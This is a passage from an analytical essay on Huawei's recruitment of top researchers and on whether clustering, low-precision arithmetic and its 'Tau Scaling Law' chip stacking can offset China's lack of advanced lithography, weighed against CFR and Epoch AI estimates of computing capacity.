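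Huawei disclosed less about its hiring in 2024. Liu (2024) noted in *Huawei Kicks Off Global Hiring Drive Under Top Minds Scheme* that the company's July call for applicants gave neither salaries nor the number of posts. People from any university and any subject could apply, but they needed a remarkable achievement, such as publishing important research, registering a patent or winning a major international competition. Huawei offered recruits a world-class problem to work on and an expert mentor.

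### What the recruits work on

Yuan lists semiconductors and materials science among the subjects in which Huawei wanted recruits. The recruits whose names are public mostly do something else.

| Recruit | Hired | Research field or work at Huawei | Known departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong Zhao | 2019 | Automatic design of neural networks | |
| Zuo Pengfei | 2019 | Computer memory and storage | |
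| Zhang Ji | 2020 | Using AI to tune databases | |
| Yao Ting | 2020 | Data storage | |
| Peng Zhihui | 2020 | Ascend AI chips | Robotics start-up AgiBot |
| Ding Wenchao | 2020 | Self-driving cars | Robotics start-up |
| Li Yinchuan | 2020 | AI research at Noah's Ark | Robotics start-up |
| Liao Minghui | 2021 | Computer vision | |
| Zhou Shunbo | 2021 | Robotics | Robotics start-up, founded March 2026 |
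| Ning Boyu | 2023 | Algorithms for wireless networks | Research post in Sweden, August 2026 |

Liao Minghui, who was in the top band, had written more than ten papers on teaching computers to find and read text in photographs, according to Cheng (2021) in *Huawei fat paychecks premiumize tech talent*. That work is useful for phones and cloud services, but it won't help make chips.

Of these ten people, only Peng worked on chips, and he has left. Several of the others may have helped Huawei sell chips, since customers buy AI chips partly for the software that runs on them. None is known for work on lithography, etching or materials. The list is a small, unrepresentative sample of more than 300 people, and a company under sanctions has good reason to keep quiet about anyone who works on chip manufacturing. Still, Liu gave AI, smart devices, cloud computing, vehicles and smart manufacturing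 as examples of where the 2024 recruits would work, and did not include chips.

The scheme would also be far too small to staff a chip industry. Cheng cites a forecast in a Chinese white paper that the country would be short of 250,000 chip professionals by 2022.

Another group of recruits fits that need much better. Around 2022, Huawei hired the 3,000 or more graduates of universities in remote regions whom Ren mentioned to the programming coaches in November 2025. It trained them for chipmaking and precision manufacturing. Wang's headline, *Huawei founder sees oversupply risk, reveals training of 3,000 chip specialists*, describes them all as chip specialists, which goes slightly beyond Ren's claim. The group was about ten times the size of the Genius Youth intake of 2020 and 2021, and Huawei began training them once it had no foundry to make its best chips.

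The example of these workers supports half of Ren's argument. Talented people do turn up in remote places, and Huawei turned these into skilled workers in about three years. But they were learning to run a production process, which is the training one would expect if the shortage were in manufacturing, and it required no new theory.

### Whether money attracts the best researchers

Yau thinks that high pay is the wrong way to attract top scientists. He was the first ethnic Chinese mathematician to win a Fields Medal, and he now trains students at Tsinghua University. In the CCTV interview of August 2026, he said that the most important factor was whether a country had fertile academic soil, not pay. According to the write-up, that means able colleagues, free discussion, steady support and an understanding that research takes a long time. A month earlier, he had called it completely absurd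 to offer a professor 10 million yuan to settle in, as some Chinese institutions do. In *基础研究要讲“兴趣”，人才引进不能“以钱为主”*, Jiang Lelai (蒋乐来, 2026) reports that Yau said good scientists do not come for money alone and care about having excellent students.

He also has doubts about picking geniuses, and says he does not believe they exist. One of his important results took six years, and he spent the first three on the wrong approach. He has noticed that students trained for competitions often give up on a problem after a month or two without progress. Huawei, however, counts a prize at a major competition as evidence that someone belongs in its Genius Youth program.

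Lafforgue's account offers limited support for Yau's view. He talked about engineers who used Galois theory and did not mention his salary, but people rarely discuss their pay with reporters.

Ren would accept much of this, since he also asks for patience with theorists, but he is less uneasy about money than Yau. He has said that the United States is strong because of its talent and that China should learn from it how to attract people. In July 2023 he told staff that "Huawei will save talent, not US dollars", according to the South China Morning Post article *Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei urges US-sanctioned tech giant to grow talent base*. In the same speech he said the company could explore more widely in research than in its products. He offers recruits a large salary and a hard problem to work on.

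Some of them stopped finding the problem interesting. Ning Boyu joined in the top band and left in August 2026 after 1,137 days. *华为天才少年宁博宇离职！放弃百万年薪，回村卖玉米* (Bianews, 2026) quotes his farewell post, in which he compared his quarterly targets to the fixed routine of killing monsters in the video game *League of Legends*. He was at ease only when helping colleagues with difficult technical problems, and he worried that AI would take over his work, which included deriving formulas and writing patents. He planned to rest in his home village and then take up a European fellowship at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, where a postdoctoral researcher earns a fraction of his old salary.

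Ning's quarterly targets are hard to reconcile with Ren's 60 billion yuan for research without targets. Perhaps his job was funded from the product budget. If so, Huawei hired him in its highest band for exceptional researchers but then put him on the side of the company where it measures results every quarter.

The founders of robotics companies left for different reasons. In 2025 investors put more than 73.5 billion yuan into Chinese firms building robots and other machines with AI, up from 1.6 billion in 2020, according to KPMG figures cited by DoNews. Zhou's company raised money four times in its first half-year. Huawei's salaries no longer stand out either. By July 2026 the best AI graduates could get 6 million yuan a year, three times Huawei's top band, according to the headline of China Newsweek's *等不及毕业了！年薪600万抢人* (2026). The article lists where 14 new graduates of a Tsinghua language-processing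 laboratory went, and none joined Huawei. Four joined ByteDance, three went to the laboratory's spin-offs, one went to DeepSeek, and the rest stayed in research at universities and institutes.

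## Whether mathematics can make up for missing machines

Huawei's researchers have to work with the chips that Chinese foundries can make. Ren told *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the company uses mathematics to compensate for physics, "non-Moore" methods to compensate for Moore's law, and clusters to compensate for weaker single chips. He added, in Schneider's translation, that with stacking and clustering, Huawei's computing results match the state of the art. His critics answer that these methods still need a large supply of chips, which depends on machines China cannot buy.

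### Mathematics for physics

An AI chip spends much of its time multiplying numbers and adding up the results. Engineers can speed this up without smaller transistors by using fewer binary digits for each number. To multiply two eight-digit whole numbers, a circuit multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes 64 small products. Four-digit numbers need only 16. The mathematical problem is to work out how much engineers can round the numbers before the AI model's answers get worse.

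Using shorter numbers does make Huawei's chips faster. Its Ascend 950 reaches about 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) with eight-bit numbers and 2 petaflops with four-bit ones, according to a 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap to 2031 by the research institute Epoch AI. But Nvidia also uses shorter numbers, and its B300 chip reaches 13.5 petaflops with four-bit ones. Ren said in 2025 that nobody can cut China off from software, because it consists of mathematics and code, but Nvidia can use the same mathematics. To narrow the gap, Huawei needs methods that Nvidia doesn't have, or that help weak chips more than strong ones.

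The young Russian engineer's algorithm, which Ren described to the programming coaches in November 2025, might have been an example of mathematics making up for missing machines. In Huawei's minutes he called it a "remainder algorithm" and gave no details. The name suggests a residue number system, in which a computer replaces each number with its remainders after division by several small numbers. With 3, 5 and 7 as the divisors, 8 becomes (2, 3, 1) and 9 becomes (0, 4, 2). To multiply 8 by 9, the chip multiplies each pair of remainders separately and again keeps only the remainders, so 3 × 4 = 12 becomes 2 after division by 5. The result is (0, 2, 2), and the only number from 0 to 104 with those remainders is 72. No part has to wait for a digit carried over from another, so several small, fast circuits can work side by side. But comparing numbers, or turning them back into ordinary ones,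 takes extra work.

Ren can fairly cite this case as an example of talent finding a possible improvement without a new machine. His critics can point out that Huawei didn't use the improvement because the chip it had already designed still wasn't ready for production. A new multiplier would have meant redoing part of the layout and checking it all again. The case suggests that Huawei had more ideas than it could build into chips, but it doesn't prove that manufacturing was to blame, since software or design problems can also delay a chip.

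### Clusters for single chips

If *N* chips each work at speed *r*, and the cluster uses a fraction *e* of that speed, the total is *N* × *r* × *e*. A thousand chips of speed 1 at 90 per cent efficiency deliver 900 units of work. At the same efficiency, it would take 2,000 chips half as fast to match them. But chips in a cluster sit idle while they wait for data from one another. If the larger cluster is only 75 per cent efficient, it needs 2,400 chips.

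Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated the Huawei system's speed at about 300 petaflops and Nvidia's at about 180, using 16-bit numbers. Each Ascend chip was less than a third as fast as its Nvidia counterpart, but Huawei used more than five times as many. Huawei's system would stay ahead as long as it used its computing capacity more than 60 per cent as efficiently as Nvidia's. According to Asia Times, SemiAnalysis concluded that Huawei was a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in the system that links them.

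Huawei's approach used more electricity. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the CloudMatrix drew about 559 kilowatts and the NVL72 about 145, and Huawei's system used roughly 2.3 times as much power for each unit of computing. China can probably accept the higher power use. Ren counts the country's power stations and grid among its advantages in AI.

A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that Huawei's 910C chip contained processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) from TSMC and memory from South Korea. TSMC had unlawfully made nearly three million such dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), a study from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. So the system that best supports Ren's remark about clusters relied on the foreign foundry that Huawei was supposed to have lost access to. This makes it poor evidence that skill can replace a foundry,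 though it is still good evidence of Huawei's skill in networking.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 with 8,192 chips. At 2 petaflops each, they total 16,384 petaflops, about as much as 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s, or 17 racks of 72. Nvidia's network lets all 72 chips in a rack send data at full speed at once. Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in groups of 64, then 1,024, then 8,192, and congestion may slow messages between distant groups. Good software raises *e* by keeping most of the traffic local.

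Ren's remedy does apply to software, which needs talented people but no lithography. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* ranks software as China's second bottleneck, after chip manufacturing. In one test, a change of software raised the output of the same Nvidia rack almost fivefold. Still, *e* can never exceed 1. Mathematicians can also find algorithms that need fewer operations, but once these are published, they help every other chipmaker too.

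### The Tau Scaling Law

At a conference on 25 May 2026, He Tingbo of HiSilicon gave Ren's "non-Moore" methods a name, the Tau Scaling Law. Huawei expects it to yield chips that perform as well as the 1.4-nanometre generation by 2031, according to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026). Huawei and its foundry, SMIC, were then about five years behind TSMC, according to an estimate in Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

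Tau (τ) is the time a signal takes to travel along a chip's critical paths, the slow routes that limit the chip's speed. In the simplest model of a wire, the delay is its resistance multiplied by its capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change the wire's voltage. Both grow with length, so doubling a wire's length quadruples the delay. Engineers have traditionally shortened the wires by shrinking everything on the chip. Huawei tries to reduce the delay by other means, and calls its main technique LogicFolding.

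Huawei folds a circuit by dividing it between two stacked layers of silicon. A signal that used to cross hundreds of micrometres of chip now drops a few micrometres to the layer below. The layers connect through tiny copper pads, which fuse when the factory presses the wafers together and heats them. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) reports that the first folded chip has 50 million of these pads, spaced 1.5 micrometres apart. Some of the most advanced commercial chips have connections about 10 micrometres apart.

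She reports that the new phone chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in its predecessor. Huawei had needed the previous three years to achieve as large an increase by shrinking transistors. This time the figure rose because it counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, not because the transistors suddenly got smaller. Each of the two dies measures about 121 square millimetres, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), against 122 for the single die of an earlier chip. Huawei now has to process nearly twice as much silicon for each phone to get about 50% more transistors.

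Many engineers expected the folded chip to overheat. He Tingbo answers them with the standard formula for the power a chip uses while computing:

*P* = *αCV*²*f*

Here *α* is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle, *C* the capacitance, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock frequency. Shorter wires reduce *C*, but she says that lower voltage saved more, and her figures for the part of the chip that runs AI support this. That part matches its predecessor's speed at a 63 per cent lower clock frequency and at 0.55 volts instead of 0.85. Those two changes alone would cut power to 0.37 × (0.55/0.85)², or about 15 per cent of the old level. Huawei measured 34 per cent. The difference makes sense because the new design has more circuitry to drive, with four large cores in place of one large and two small ones. So Huawei saved power largely by running more hardware at a lower frequency and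 voltage. This is good engineering, but it requires manufacturing more transistors.

She acknowledges that at full speed the main blocks produce more heat per square millimetre than the old chip did. One block, the signal processor, did so even at the same speed, because its area shrank more than its power use. She expects the main processor cores to need another three to five years of work. Her comparisons are all with Huawei's previous chip, so they don't measure how far Huawei has caught up with anyone else.

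Outsiders could examine the Kirin 9050 Pro chip after Huawei launched its Mate 90 phones on 1 October. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, asked how much logic Huawei had really stacked, since the lower die is mostly memory and input-output circuits. The answer depends on what counts as folding. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, writes that each major block does span both dies, with its calculating circuits on top and their fast memory directly below. The American company AMD already sells processors with extra memory on a separate bonded die, but Huawei's connections are much denser.

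Yield, the share of chips that work, is also in doubt. Only the Mate 90 Pro Max, at 9,499 yuan, and the more exclusive versions carry the fully folded chip. One analyst quoted by 凤凰网 suspected that too few finished stacks work to supply the cheaper models, but this is only a guess, since companies tend to save their best chip for expensive phones anyway. The research firm Bernstein called the chip an underrated breakthrough and estimated that Huawei had cut its lag behind Apple from four years to three, though it too named yield and heat as unsolved problems in mass production. Qualcomm's reported decision to license the patents suggests that the idea has value even to a company that can use the best foundries.

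In July 2026 Ren called the Tau Scaling Law "the only path forward for Huawei to break the siege". Tens of thousands of employees had worked on it for six years, he said in remarks reported in *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao, 2026). He added that other manufacturers have several paths and that Huawei did not mean to replace anything. This was more modest than his claim a year earlier that there was no need to worry about chips. He also conceded something to his critics, since Huawei took this path because it could not get the machines for the usual one.

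### Machines, yield and volume

Critics point first to lithography. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest layers in several passes, which slows production and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead until 2030, and thinks China is unlikely to have advanced lithography machines of its own before then.

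Yield makes matters worse for AI chips, because they are large. Suppose that 70 per cent of phone dies of 137 square millimetres are free of defects. A die of 800 square millimetres has the area of 5.8 phone dies, all of which would have to be good, so its yield would be 0.7 to the power of 5.8, or about 12 per cent. Folding needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work, but little more than 1 per cent of the large ones. Huawei has already reduced its AI dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably for this reason. On the same assumption, about an eighth of stacks that size would work. Huawei does not plan to fold an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its own chips in 2028, on a much finer process.

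The two studies estimate each company's total computing power differently. CFR took each chip's performance from the companies' published roadmaps and multiplied it by the number each company might make. For Huawei it used a median case, based on the high end of public estimates, and an aggressive case with twice as many chips. Epoch AI worked from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor, because it considers this Huawei's tightest constraint. It then converted each company's output into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. Huawei's 1.5 million chips were equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million.

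| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Nvidia chips in 2026 | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR, median case | 1 million | 6.75 million | under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| CFR, aggressive case | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4%, falling to 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 240,000 | 5.9 million | about 0.5%, rising to 1% in 2028 |

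Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives a figure below 1 per cent, but it counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compares them with those of several American companies.

Linking chips together lets Huawei build a few very large computers, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. Even in its aggressive case, CFR calculates that Huawei could make only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks. If each SuperPoD equals 17 racks, Huawei's total would equal about 10,000 racks.

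CFR was arguing against selling better Nvidia chips to China, and a low estimate of Huawei's capacity suited its case. Its aggressive assumptions partly address that concern, and Epoch AI reached a similar result by counting memory. The two estimates are not fully independent because both rely on the same roadmaps for chip performance, and Epoch AI describes its estimate of smuggled memory as highly speculative. But only an enormous error would change the conclusion. To close a 26-fold gap with software alone, Huawei would need to get 26 times as much useful work as Nvidia from each unit of rated computing power, and it probably now gets less than Nvidia does.

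Huawei's immediate shortage in 2026 is memory, according to Epoch AI's study, because it has nearly used up the foreign stock that Chinese firms built up before American controls took effect. Counting only Chinese-made memory for Huawei, the study estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much computing in total. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to fall to 11-fold as Chinese factories expand, but its lead in computing per gigabyte to rise to 9-fold. Production capacity is the main obstacle now, and chip quality, which depends heavily on lithography machines such as EUV, matters more later.

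Comparison with Nvidia is a severe test, though, because Nvidia supplies much of the world, and a country could be independent in chips while making far fewer. In the more careful part of his June 2025 interview, Ren claimed only that clusters met Huawei's "current needs". Huawei also does better on some other measures. On Epoch AI's assumed prices, the best version of the Ascend 950 moves as much data to and from memory per dollar as the B300, which matters for running trained AI models. But *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that China was relatively behind in computing power and that Huawei's supplies were constrained.

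Ren told the *New York Times* in October 2026 that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips. In the interview, published on 26 November, he also asked the reporters to pass on his thanks to Donald Trump, whose sanctions had pushed Huawei towards self-reliance. *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) gives an account of the interview. Ren gave no date for overtaking the United States, so forecasts that stop at 2027 or 2030 can't refute him. But given those forecasts, he needs to explain why Huawei, which is falling further behind in total computing power, should later come out ahead.

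Liao Heng, Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist, argues that Nvidia and its suppliers will soon reach a physical limit because they cannot keep shrinking transistors and adding more silicon and memory to each chip forever, Ma Si (2026) reports in *Western chip giants could hit their limits*. If he is right, Huawei will already have years of practice at improving chips by other means when its rivals need to do the same. But TSMC plans two more generations by 2029, and Nvidia will have been stacking chips for two years before Huawei folds its first Ascend chip.
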